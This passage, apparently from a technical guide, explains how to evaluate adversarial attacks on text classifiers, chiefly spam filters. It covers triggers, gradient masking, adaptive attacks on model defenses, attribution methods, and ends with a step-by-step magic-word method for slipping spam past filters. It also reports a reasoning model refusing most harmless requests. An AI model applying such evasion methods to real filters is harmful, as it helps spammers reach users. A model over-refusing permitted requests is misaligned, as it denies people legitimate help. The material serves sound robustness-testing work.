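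When a tester uses several searches, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best result for each input. If the first search gets 392 messages through, or 40 percent, and a second gets 300 through, 100 of them new, the combined total is 492, or 50.2 percent. The random baseline then needs the combined budget of both searches.

### How the threshold changes the rate

An operator can change the measured rate by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. Suppose five spam messages have logits of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an attack lowers each by 3.

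| Threshold (logit) | Blocked before | Blocked after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.5 lowers the attack success rate, but it also lets more spam through, both with and without the attack. The two messages with the lowest scores were easy to get past the filter at a threshold of 0. At 2.5, the filter misses them even without an attack, so the success rate no longer counts them. At 4.5, the rate rises again.

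Lowering the threshold can also make a filter look robust just because it blocks more mail. If a filter blocks everything, attacks that try to get spam through have a success rate of zero, but all legitimate mail is blocked too. The tester should therefore report the false positive rate at the same threshold, and compare two filters at thresholds that give them equal false positive rates. A lower threshold makes it easier for attackers to get legitimate mail blocked, because the scores don't have to rise as far.

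Testing several thresholds may require several searches, because many searches stop as soon as the verdict changes. The edited message may then score only just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would block it, although a longer search might have got it through. The tester can avoid repeating the search by using the whole budget on every message and saving the lowest score.

### Changed verdicts that are not errors

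A changed verdict is a false alarm if no typed text could produce the token sequence, if the edit made the message unreadable, or if it changed the correct label. Software can check the first condition, so it makes sense to do that before asking people to read the messages.

A search that adds word fragments can produce token sequences that real text never would. For example, it might add "inv" and "oice", which decode to "invoice". If the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats "invoice" as a single token, the classifier will never receive the two fragments from real text, and a verdict that depends on them is an artifact. An added fragment can also merge with the last word of the original message.

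The tester checks for this by resubmitting the whole edited message as text, after applying any cleaning the mail service would do, such as removing formatting code. If the tokens change in the process but the spam still gets through, the classifier has still failed.

Length limits can also make a trigger's success misleading. Many models read only a fixed number of tokens, so text added at the start of a long message can push the spammer's offer past the limit. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't depend on the trigger's particular words. The random-token baseline helps reveal it, because random tokens of the same length would have the same effect.

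A common measure of readability is a language model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. If the typical probability is 1 in 50, the loss is about 3.9, and if it is 1 in 5,000, the loss is about 8.5. Real spam is often badly written, so the tester should compare edited messages with ordinary spam and have people read the outliers. A low loss shows that the text is predictable, but the edits may still have made its label wrong.

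People need to judge whether an edited text still deserves its original label. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the edits preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one favorable film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", which was some reason to classify the review differently. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules on similarity and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

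Loose rules can also make a weaker search look stronger. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted replacements that were less similar to the original words. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

An attack that only adds text avoids bad synonyms, but it can still change the correct label. For example, adding a note that the message above is a scam and should be deleted may turn the whole into a legitimate warning. Reviewers should therefore label the messages under the written policy. They should see edited and unedited messages in random order, without the classifier's verdicts. The unedited messages show how often reviewers disagree with the original labels even when nothing has been changed.

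In the constructed example, suppose 20 of the 392 changed verdicts disappear after decoding and retokenizing, which leaves 372. Reviewers then read a random sample of 100 of the remaining messages and decide that 10 are unreadable or no longer spam. The estimate is then 335 genuine failures, or 34 percent of the 980 blocked messages, with a 95 percent margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The 49 successes from random tokens need the same checks, or the comparison would be biased against the gradient search.

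Using a language model in place of reviewers is cheaper but can bias the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the automatic judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates still average 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Nobody needs a judge to read a spam filter's verdict, so here these errors can arise only among the messages whose verdict changed. The tester should compare the judge with human reviewers separately for each filter and each search.

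### Triggers that nobody would write

Gradient searches often return strings of unrelated words, and researchers disagree about how much these strings prove. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* points out that they are easy to detect. The words in one earlier trigger appeared an average of 14 times in a film-review dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. If honest users never write such text and a simple check would catch it, fixing the weakness may not seem worth the time.

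A meaningless string still shows which tokens affect the model's output, and adding it is less likely to change the correct label than adding a meaningful phrase. A spammer also may not need the string to look natural, as long as the offer stays readable. Morris and colleagues note that some attackers don't need to hide their edits, such as people who share an illegal document with readers who don't mind that it was altered. Unnatural triggers are therefore reasonable evidence about missed spam, but much weaker evidence about blocked legitimate mail.

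Researchers have tried to answer the objection that triggers look unnatural by searching for ones that read naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* ran its search from 256 starting points and ranked the phrases by a combination of classifier accuracy and language-model loss. Adding "combined energy efficiency" to negative film reviews reduced accuracy from 82.6 to 20.0 percent, although the phrase has no obvious bearing on whether a film is good. An eight-word phrase reduced it to 8.6 percent. An eight-word trigger from the earlier method of Wallace and colleagues, which did not require triggers to read naturally, reduced it to 2.9 percent.

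People in the study also judged 44 percent of the texts with the paper's new triggers to be natural, compared with 23 percent of those with earlier triggers and 83 percent of real texts. The new triggers are harder to notice than the earlier ones, but people still found something wrong with more than half of the texts that contained them.

When a trigger is a natural phrase, its meaning makes it harder to keep the original label correct. The same paper tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a trigger about women taking a photo to that sentence reduced accuracy from 89.8 percent to zero. But a sentence with an unsupported claim about a photo may no longer follow from the first, so the model's new answer could often have been right.

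*Universal Adversarial Triggers* has a similar problem. Its method kept only candidates that fit common grammatical patterns and penalized phrases to which a language model assigned low probability. The resulting triggers were easier to read and reduced accuracy to 4 percent on positive reviews and 12 percent on negative ones. But the paper's examples are still plain insults or praise, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", so the low accuracy is poor evidence of brittleness.

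### Searches that fail too easily

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. As Athalye and colleagues observe, one working attack shows that a defense can fail, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If none of 1,000 random ten-token strings gets a message past the filter, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all such strings would work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that still allows for up to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ successful strings.

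A search can also stop too soon. If the loss is still falling when the budget runs out, the success rate is only a lower limit, and the tester should extend the search. Using only one starting point is another common weakness. If a search from one start misses 40 percent of vulnerable messages, five starts with independent outcomes would miss only about 1 percent. Starts are rarely fully independent, so the improvement will usually be smaller, but a tester can keep adding them until new ones stop finding new classifier failures.

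### When the gradient carries no useful signal

More steps and more starting points may not help an attack if the gradient is useless. Gradient masking occurs when small edits can change a model's classification but its gradients don't help a search find them. One cause is the model's extreme confidence in its predictions.

Suppose a spam message has a logit of 3, or a spam probability of 0.953, and a search ranks edits by their effect on the probability. Adding one token lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.881, so the search keeps it. Four tokens that each lowered the logit by 1 would bring it to −1 and get the message through.

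Multiplying all the model's logits by 10 doesn't change their signs, so with a threshold of 0.5 every verdict stays the same. The message's logit is now 30, and the first token lowers it to 20. Both probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The derivative of the probability with respect to the logit, p(1 − p), is computed as zero, so the gradient ranks every token equally. Running the classifier on each candidate doesn't help, because they all appear to have a probability of 1. The search then chooses tokens at random, and the tester may conclude that the filter is robust even though the same four tokens would still defeat it.

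A search that minimizes −log(1 − p) can avoid this particular problem if the software computes the loss from the logit s, as log(1 + eˢ), instead of rounding the probability first. The derivative with respect to s is then p, which is close to 1 for these messages.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a film-review classifier overconfident by rescaling its logits. This left its accuracy on normal reviews at 89.0 percent but raised its accuracy under attack by TextFooler from 17.8 to 54.4 percent. They then recalibrated a copy of the model by adjusting the scale so that its probabilities fit a set of labeled reviews. When they attacked this copy and tested the edited reviews on the overconfident model, accuracy fell back to 17.8 percent.

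Developers can accidentally make a classifier seem more robust than it is. Raina and colleagues tested one adversarial training method that rescaled gradients during training, which made the model almost 100 percent confident in nearly every prediction. Under attack by TextFooler, the model classified 56.5 percent of reviews correctly before recalibration but only 18.4 percent after it. Extreme underconfidence can also mislead an attack's search. Ordinary recalibration didn't fully correct this, so Raina and colleagues chose the scaling factor that gave the lowest accuracy under attack on a validation set.

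Athalye and colleagues describe three other causes in image classifiers. A step with no usable derivative breaks the gradient calculation, randomness makes a single gradient unreliable, and a very long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or explode. Text systems can have the first two problems. A spelling corrector in front of a spam filter has no ordinary derivative, and a filter that randomly drops words gives a different gradient each time.

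Testers can work around each cause of masked gradients. If a step has no derivative, the tester can run the real step in the forward pass and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For example, if a corrector leaves most words alone, the tester can compute the gradient as if it changed nothing. If the defense is random, the tester averages the gradient over several random draws. For very long computations, Athalye and colleagues rewrite the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. They examined nine image defenses from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

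They also list five warning signs, which a tester can adapt to text:

- One round of search works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- The search sometimes fails even with no limit on the edits. With complete freedom it could replace the spam with a legitimate message, so it should always succeed.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient search finds none.
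- Allowing more added tokens doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign appeared in one of the image defenses, whose developers reported 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack. When they attacked it with adversarial images made on a different model, accuracy was only 67 percent. The white-box attack should have been at least as strong, because it used more information about the defended model. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that blocked the gradient and reduced accuracy to 30 percent.

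In text, signs of gradient masking can also come from a poor search, since the gradient can rank distant tokens badly even without masking. The tester still has to improve the search before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

The absence of warning signs doesn't rule out gradient masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, since they don't cover every case. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, name three checks against masking in a malware detector, but say that its strong result against one optimization-based attack is probably due to "gradient disruption", which is a reason to suspect masking.

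### Fitting the search to the defense

An attack with a working gradient can still fail if its search ignores how the defense works. Suppose a spam filter deletes every word that isn't in a dictionary before it classifies the message. A search that adds word fragments will fail because the filter removes them, but one limited to dictionary words might succeed. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how the defense works.

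Repeating a published adaptive attack may not be enough to show that a classifier is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated or substantially weakened thirteen defenses from leading conferences. The developers of nearly all of these defenses had already run adaptive tests, but some had reused attacks designed for earlier defenses. No single method worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be fully automated.

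One recurring fault was a loss that didn't measure success properly, so a search could minimize it perfectly and still fail to change the verdict. For example, suppose a spam system blocks a message if either a classifier or a separate fluency check rejects it. A search that minimizes only the classifier's loss may find gibberish that the classifier accepts and the fluency check blocks. The tester needs a loss that covers both parts, or a search limited to text that passes the fluency check. The grammar and language-model constraints in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* would be one starting point.

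Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack that covers the whole defense and adding complexity only if that attack fails. They also found that black-box attacks sometimes worked better than gradient-based ones, so black-box attacks are worth trying even when a developer has full access to the weights.

Newer systems can also appear robust until they face attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses for language models. The original evaluations of most of these defenses found almost no successful attacks, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

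## Finding out why a token changes the verdict

If a spam message still gets through after every check for false alarms, the added text changed the verdict, but the tester doesn't yet know which of the added words mattered or why. The verdict can change in the same way for several reasons that need different fixes, so a tester should treat the words a search returns as possible causes. The easiest follow-up experiments use only the message itself, while later ones need other messages and the training data.

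### Experiments on the message

In a constructed example, a fake invoice has a logit of 1.5, and the filter blocks anything above 0. Adding the trigger "parish minutes Tuesday" lowers the logit to −0.9. The tester deletes words from the trigger and reruns the filter.

| Text added | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | blocked |
| "parish minutes Tuesday" | −0.9 | allowed |
| "minutes Tuesday" | 1.2 | blocked |
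| "parish Tuesday" | −0.6 | allowed |
| "parish minutes" | −0.8 | allowed |
| "parish" | −0.5 | allowed |

"Parish" gets the message through on its own, while the other two words fail without it. The tester should try each word alone as well as deleting it from the full trigger, because if two words were each enough to get the message through, deleting either one would not change the verdict and both would look unimportant.

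Deletion also changes the length and grammar of the text. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the resulting text is often unlike what the classifier normally receives, so the verdict may change because the text is odd and not because the word is missing. A common alternative is to replace the word with a mask, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during their original training. Masking keeps the length the same, but a classifier later trained on labeled messages without masks may respond to the mask itself.

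A better test is to swap the suspect word for several neutral ones, since any single replacement may have an unusual weight of its own. The replacements should be the same part of speech, about as common in the training mail, and made of the same number of tokens. Suppose "village", "harbor" and "museum" give logits of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3. The effect then comes from "parish" itself rather than from having an extra noun at that position. If "chapel" and "vicar" also get the invoice past the filter, the filter is responding to a group of related words.

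Software can suggest replacements, but BERT has drawbacks for this. When Balkır and colleagues used it to fill the gaps, it gave nearly all the probability to one or a few very common words. They also cite a finding that BERT predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time. Putting the original word back can't change the verdict, so predictable words look unimportant even if the classifier relies on them. Balkır and colleagues instead used a text generator that fills each gap with one to seven tokens.

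Next, the tester moves the suspect token to the start, the middle and the end of the message. If it changes the verdict in only one place, the filter may be responding to the position or to a neighboring word. Wallace and colleagues tried this on models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Each trigger contained a wrong answer chosen in advance, surrounded by words from the search, and it succeeded if the model selected exactly that answer. The trigger for "why" questions depended on word order. It succeeded 31.6 percent of the time at the start of the paragraph and 37.4 percent at the end, but shuffling its words reduced the average to 1.7 percent. The trigger for "who" questions depended mainly on position. Shuffling its words lowered its success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 percent, while moving it to the end of the paragraph lowered the rate to 13.5 percent.

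### Experiments on other messages

A word that changes the verdict on one invoice may have no effect on other messages. To check, the tester inserts it into several hundred unrelated messages, both spam and legitimate. For comparison, the tester also tries a neutral word in the same places. The tester records the logits as well as the verdicts, because a word that makes mail look legitimate can't change the verdict on a message the filter already allows.

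Suppose adding "parish" lowers the average logit by 1.9 in spam and by 1.7 in legitimate mail, while adding a neutral word lowers it by 0.1 in both. The filter then treats "parish" as a sign of legitimate mail in almost any context. If "parish" instead lowered the logit by 0.8 in spam and raised it by 0.7 in legitimate mail, both classes would move toward the threshold, which would suggest that the extra text was diluting the words the filter relies on. If the effect appeared only in invoices, the tester would look for an interaction between "parish" and the vocabulary of invoices.

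Balkır and colleagues turn these experiments into two scores for an existing word in a message. Necessity is the share of cases in which changing the word changes the verdict. Sufficiency is the share in which the verdict stays the same when the word remains and other words change. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should have fairly high necessity for a hate speech verdict, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

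Balkır and colleagues found that the two scores correspond to different kinds of false positive. If a group's name has high sufficiency, the classifier is likely to flag neutral statements that mention the group. If the name has low necessity, the classifier is likely to label abuse of objects or individuals as hate speech.

The replacement text can distort a measurement of sufficiency. A generator trained on hateful posts may produce a hateful sentence around a group's name, and a good classifier would be right to flag it. The name would then look sufficient only because of the text around it. To avoid this, Balkır and colleagues trained their generator only on text labeled neutral.

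*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers took 150 harmful requests and had another model write 150 harmless ones that kept the same sensitive words. The reasoning model refused 98.67 percent of the harmful requests and 94.67 percent of the harmless ones, which suggests it was responding more to the words than to the purpose of the request. But it also refused between 59 and 94 percent of the requests in each of three other harmless sets, so some of the refusals may have had little to do with the chosen words. Replacing those words in the 150 harmless requests and counting the refusals again would help separate the two explanations.

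### Counting the token in the training data

If a token has a similar effect in many messages, the tester looks for its source in the training data. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often a token and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(token, label) = log₂ [ P(token, label) / (P(token) × P(label)) ] = log₂ [ P(label | token) / P(label) ]

In a made-up example, half of all training messages are spam, and "ferry" occurs in 40 messages, 36 of them spam. Spam makes up 0.9 of the messages with "ferry", so the word's PMI with spam is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. Its PMI with legitimate mail is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. A PMI of zero would mean that "ferry" carried no information about the label.

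PMI ignores how many messages lie behind the proportion. A word that occurs in a single message, which happens to be spam, has a PMI of log₂(1/0.5) = 1, the highest possible value here. Gardner and colleagues note that a strict ranking by PMI would therefore return words that appear only once. They propose a significance test, which compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ expected if the word had no connection with the label:

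z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. For "ferry", z is 0.4/√(0.25/40), or about 5.1. The threshold for z has to allow for the number of words tested, which a Bonferroni correction does by dividing the acceptable false alarm rate by that number. With 28,000 words and a rate of 0.01, as in one dataset that Gardner and colleagues examined, z has to exceed about 4.96.

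| Messages with the word | Of these, spam | PMI with spam | z | Above 4.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | no |
| 10 | 9 | 0.85 | 2.5 | no |
| 40 | 36 | 0.85 | 5.1 | yes |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 0.08 | 6.0 | yes |

The words in the second and third rows have the same PMI but very different amounts of evidence behind them. A neutral word has about a 1 percent chance of nine or more in ten, as the earlier coin-tossing calculation showed, but only about a 1 in 11 million chance of 36 or more in 40.

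A token's skew can fail the significance test and still explain why the token changes the verdict, because the model learned from the actual messages, including any chance patterns in them. The test helps the tester judge whether the skew arose by chance or from how the developer collected the mail.

Wallace and colleagues handled rare words by smoothing, which meant adding 100 to the counts before computing PMI. If the tester adds 100 to both the spam and legitimate counts for each word, the PMI of "ferry" falls to 0.18 and that of the nine-in-ten word falls to 0.05. This removes rare words from the top of the list, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary, and the ranking still places large skews above small ones that have strong evidence.

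Small skews can matter too. Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a model with no other text. Many of the high-z words were common ones such as "for" and "to". On one dataset of sentence pairs, the model's average probability for the associated label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, with a different model, the difference was 2.2 points for the one label they report. They caution that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the word in a sentence.

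### Comparing triggers with the counts

The use of triggers to analyze models goes back to Wallace and colleagues, who compared the words their searches found with the training data. Their sentence-pair task used the SNLI dataset, which labels a pair "entailment" when the second sentence follows from the first. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43 percent of the entailment examples as contradictions. "Nobody" also had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the contradiction label of any word in the second sentences.

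"Nobody" is a slightly awkward example because placing it in front of a sentence could be read as denying the sentence. The other results are harder to explain that way. Wallace and colleagues also tried adding words that had high PMI with contradiction, without running the search. "No" reduced accuracy on the entailment examples to 2.26 percent, and "tv", which has no negative meaning, reduced it to 1.45 percent. Anyone with the training data could have found these words by counting, without access to the model's weights.

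The triggers matched the counts less closely for "entailment" than for "contradiction". All ten words listed for pushing the models toward "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile by PMI. Of the ten listed for "entailment", five were below the 85th percentile, and one was at the 22nd. Searches toward "entailment" also had little success. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models favor this label when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't add the right shared words to every pair, so a universal search could miss this bias even if it affected thousands of verdicts.

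Word counts explained much less for the models that select an answer from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues counted the words that appeared within four tokens of the correct answer and computed their PMI with each type of question. As expected, "because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question. But the "who" trigger contained "how" before the planted answer, and "how" never occurred in that position in the data. They also built 20 triggers for each question type from words with high PMI. The best of these for "where" questions succeeded 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for the trigger found by the search and 16.9 percent for the planted answer alone. For "why" questions, none of the 20 succeeded.

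That comparison somewhat favors the gradient search, which tries far more combinations than the 20 random ones used to test the counts. The words that never occurred near an answer are stronger evidence, since no association in those counts could explain their effect.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", and added the triggers again. The attack then succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0 percent of the time for "why". Replacing the planted city in the "where" trigger with another city didn't weaken the attack. The models had apparently learned to pick a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", largely regardless of the rest of the question.

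### Three causes and their repairs

The contrast between these tasks helps separate three causes that look the same in a list of attack results.

A dataset artifact is a token that the model has learned to associate with one label because the token appears disproportionately with that label in the training data. Its effect should appear in many unrelated messages and disappear when the tester replaces it with neutral words. The developer can fix the problem by collecting or writing training messages in which the token appears with the other label. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset about reasoning over time, applied the test from Gardner and colleagues while generating examples, and changed the vocabulary and sentence templates when words correlated with a label. A developer can't rewrite real mail this way, but can rewrite artificial training messages.

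Editing existing messages can also help, but the result depends on how often the edits change the label. Suppose 40 messages contain "ferry", 36 of them spam, and people edit them all but keep the word. If every edit changes the label, the edited set has 4 spam messages and 36 legitimate ones. If a random half of the edits in each class change the label, it has 20 of each. Gardner and colleagues recommend aiming for about half, under assumptions they admit are unrealistic for text written by people. The target is different for a developer who adds the edited messages to the originals. Changing every label would then give 40 of each, while changing half would leave 56 spam messages out of 80.

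A learned rule of thumb covers a wider pattern than any one token. Replacing the suspect token with another word of the same kind leaves the effect in place, and each word's count in the training data may look normal. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite film-review classifiers that largely ignored the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The digit "3" reveals little by itself. A spam filter might similarly learn to pass any message with a postal address and an office telephone number. Rebalancing the training data for one street name would not correct this. The developer needs training examples in which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as spam with a complete business signature.

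The boundary between an artifact and a rule isn't sharp. Ratings are associated with favorable or unfavorable reviews, so a tester who counted the whole pattern instead of its individual words would find a high PMI. When the swaps suggest a pattern, it makes sense to count it as well as the tokens.

The model may also be responding to text unlike anything in its training data. In that case, no individual word has much effect, the counts look normal, and small changes to the string destroy its effect. To check, the tester can put the same words into an ordinary sentence, such as "The parish council meets on Tuesday and I have attached the minutes." If the spam no longer gets through, the strange combination was probably responsible, and rebalancing the words would not help. The developer can instead train the model on such strings with the correct labels, teach it to be less confident about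 strange text, or send that text to a separate check.

### Input reduction

The experiments so far begin with words that a search has added. Input reduction begins with a message as someone wrote it and removes words to find out how little the model needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of word i in a text x as

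importance = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the original verdict y. The method removes the least important word, computes the importance of the remaining ones again, and repeats for as long as the verdict holds. The last text before the verdict changes contains the words that were enough to support it.

Computing importance exactly takes one run of the model per remaining word at each step, so reducing a 100-word message to one word could take about 5,000 runs. Feng and colleagues instead estimated a word's importance as the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the output, which takes one forward and one backward pass per step. In their experiments, both methods removed the same words.

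For moderation, it makes sense to start with harmless text that the classifier blocks. Suppose it blocks "Our group of deaf hikers meets at the station on Saturday" and still blocks the text when only "deaf" remains. The tester has found a word that may be causing the block, without having to guess it, and can insert it into other harmless sentences. OpenAI has used input reduction on a moderation model for this purpose. Reducing allowed text is less useful, because a classifier that allows most posts may allow an empty one.

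To study a trigger, the tester can keep the spam fixed and remove words only from the text added to it. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used a similar restriction to study why classifiers misjudge opinions about a particular subject, such as the food in a restaurant review. It never removed the words that named the subject.

The remaining words often explain the original verdict poorly. With a beam search, Feng and colleagues could often reduce a sentence or question to a single word without changing the model's answer. One model correctly classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a sentence about a man and a woman dancing, and gave the same answer for "dancing" alone. Its confidence fell only from 97.7 to 70.6 percent. People answered 76.4 percent of the original entailment examples correctly, but only 27.7 percent of the reduced ones. They also had no strong preference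 between reduced texts and texts with words removed at random.

A step-by-step record shows how this happens. In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave practice sites for two teams. The method removed "Broncos" first. A person could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model kept the right answer with roughly the same confidence. The later steps removed more words from a question that already made no sense. The tester should therefore save every step and look for the first removal that would make a person change or withhold the answer.

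Feng and colleagues attribute the nonsensical fragments to the model's overconfidence on text unlike its training data. A surviving word may therefore be a dataset artifact or just part of a fragment that the model handles badly. Inserting the word into complete, ordinary messages helps distinguish the two. If it changes verdicts there as well, overconfidence on fragments can't be the whole explanation.

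They also tried to fix the overconfidence by training the models to give less certain answers on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal sentence pairs stayed at 85.7 percent. The average length of the reduced sentences improved from 1.5 to 2.2 words, though two words are seldom enough to judge a sentence. In a filter with two labels, the least certain answer is a probability of 0.5, which may also be the operator's threshold. The operator would have to decide whether such mail goes to the inbox, the spam folder or a human reviewer.

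### Attribution and masking scores

Running the filter on every deletion, swap and insertion takes time, so testers often use scores to decide which words to examine. Gradient attribution uses the model's gradient to score each token. Different versions of the method can give the same token in the same text different scores.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. The token had an embedding of (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient of the logit there was (1.2, −0.5). One common score is the length of the gradient, √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, which measures how strongly the logit responds to a small movement of the embedding in the most sensitive direction. Another is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, which estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding became a list of zeros. The token looks influential when scored by gradient length but almost irrelevant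 when scored by the dot product.

Suppose that deleting the token lowers the logit from 1.0 to 0.4. The dot product would have captured almost none of that change, because a zero embedding isn't the same as a missing word and the estimate doesn't account for the model's curvature. Integrated gradients reduces the error from curvature by averaging gradients along a line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual embedding, but its result depends on the choice of baseline.

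Bastings and colleagues give a real example of this disagreement. In one film review, the gradient's length ranked "eastwood" as the most important token. The dot product ranked it lowest, as did LIME, a method that hides random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier was relying on actors' names would find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

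Attribution scores can also change sharply during input reduction. In one example from Feng and colleagues, "advertisement" was the most important word in a question at one step and the least important at the next, after the method had removed only the lowest-scoring word. A color-coded map of word importance makes the verdict look like a weighted sum of separate words, which is true of a linear filter but rarely of a neural one.

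Masking scores are closer to deletion because the tester runs the model on an altered text. Liu and colleagues replaced each token of a harmful request with a neutral mask and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's refusal. A request of L tokens needs L + 1 runs for each prompt format. The score is the absolute value of the change, so it doesn't distinguish a token that encourages refusal from one that discourages it. Keeping the sign would show which way each token pushes the verdict.

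The evidence that these scores find the right words is indirect. Liu and colleagues used them to choose words for new harmless training requests, retrained the model, and measured how often it refused harmless requests. The rate was 48.7 percent with standard training, 28.0 percent with words chosen by masking, 32.7 percent with words chosen by attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token, and 34.3 percent with words chosen by gradients. Words chosen at random lowered the rate to 35.3 percent. That is about two thirds of the improvement from masking, so most of the benefit apparently came from having more harmless examples. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring single tokens can overlook a cause that spans several words.

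When a word's gradient score disagrees with the result of deleting it, the tester should check whether another word in the message has the same effect. If two words are redundant, deleting either one alone may barely change the classifier's score, even though the gradient is large at both. Deleting both would show whether this is the case. If no other word has the same effect, replacing the word with several neutral ones gives better evidence than either the gradient or deletion, because the message still reads normally. Even analysis of individual neurons, which researchers have tried on guard models, needs to be checked against the verdicts on actual text.

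A developer can also find out which score works best on its own classifier. Bastings and colleagues copied three datasets, one of them toxic comments from Wikipedia, and enlarged each copy by 20 percent with artificial examples in which invented tokens determined the label. A model trained on the altered data was at least 99.7 percent accurate on new examples with the planted tokens, while one trained on the original data was right half the time. The models trained on the altered data must therefore have been using the planted tokens, and a reliable score should have ranked those tokens highest.

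Some of the most popular versions of the scores did poorly even when a single planted token determined the label, while one that other researchers had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small choices also mattered, such as whether to compute the gradient from the logit or the probability. Some planted patterns required two tokens in a particular order, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to a single spurious word. A developer who runs the same experiment should include such patterns, because a score that finds a single planted word may still miss one token of a pair.

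## What the tests show in spam filters

Researchers have found large failures in spam filters, from ones that count words to language models with billions of parameters. Many of their tests use the same few public email collections, and some of the failures come from how those collections were put together.

### Magic words in filters built on word frequencies

Some filters represent a message as a list of TF-IDF values, one for every word in the vocabulary. TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, and Vakanski (2024), in *AML in Cybersecurity*, a university lecture, gives the usual definition:

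TF-IDF = (count of the word in the message / number of words in the message) × log (number of training messages / number containing the word)

If a word occurs once in a 200-word message and in 5 of 10,000 training messages, for example, its TF-IDF value is (1/200) × log 2,000, or 0.038. A word found in 100 training messages would get 0.023, and a word found in all of them would get zero.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection*, used these values to find "magic words" that get spam past a filter. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, describe the method in these steps:

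1. Train a support vector machine (SVM) on the TF-IDF values of labeled mail. In its simplest form, an SVM adds up weighted features, as the linear filters of the early 2000s did.
2. Take spam that the SVM blocks and change its TF-IDF values in small steps until the verdict changes.
3. List the words whose values changed most.
4. Keep only the words that occur in legitimate mail and never in spam.
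5. Add those words to real spam and run the filter.

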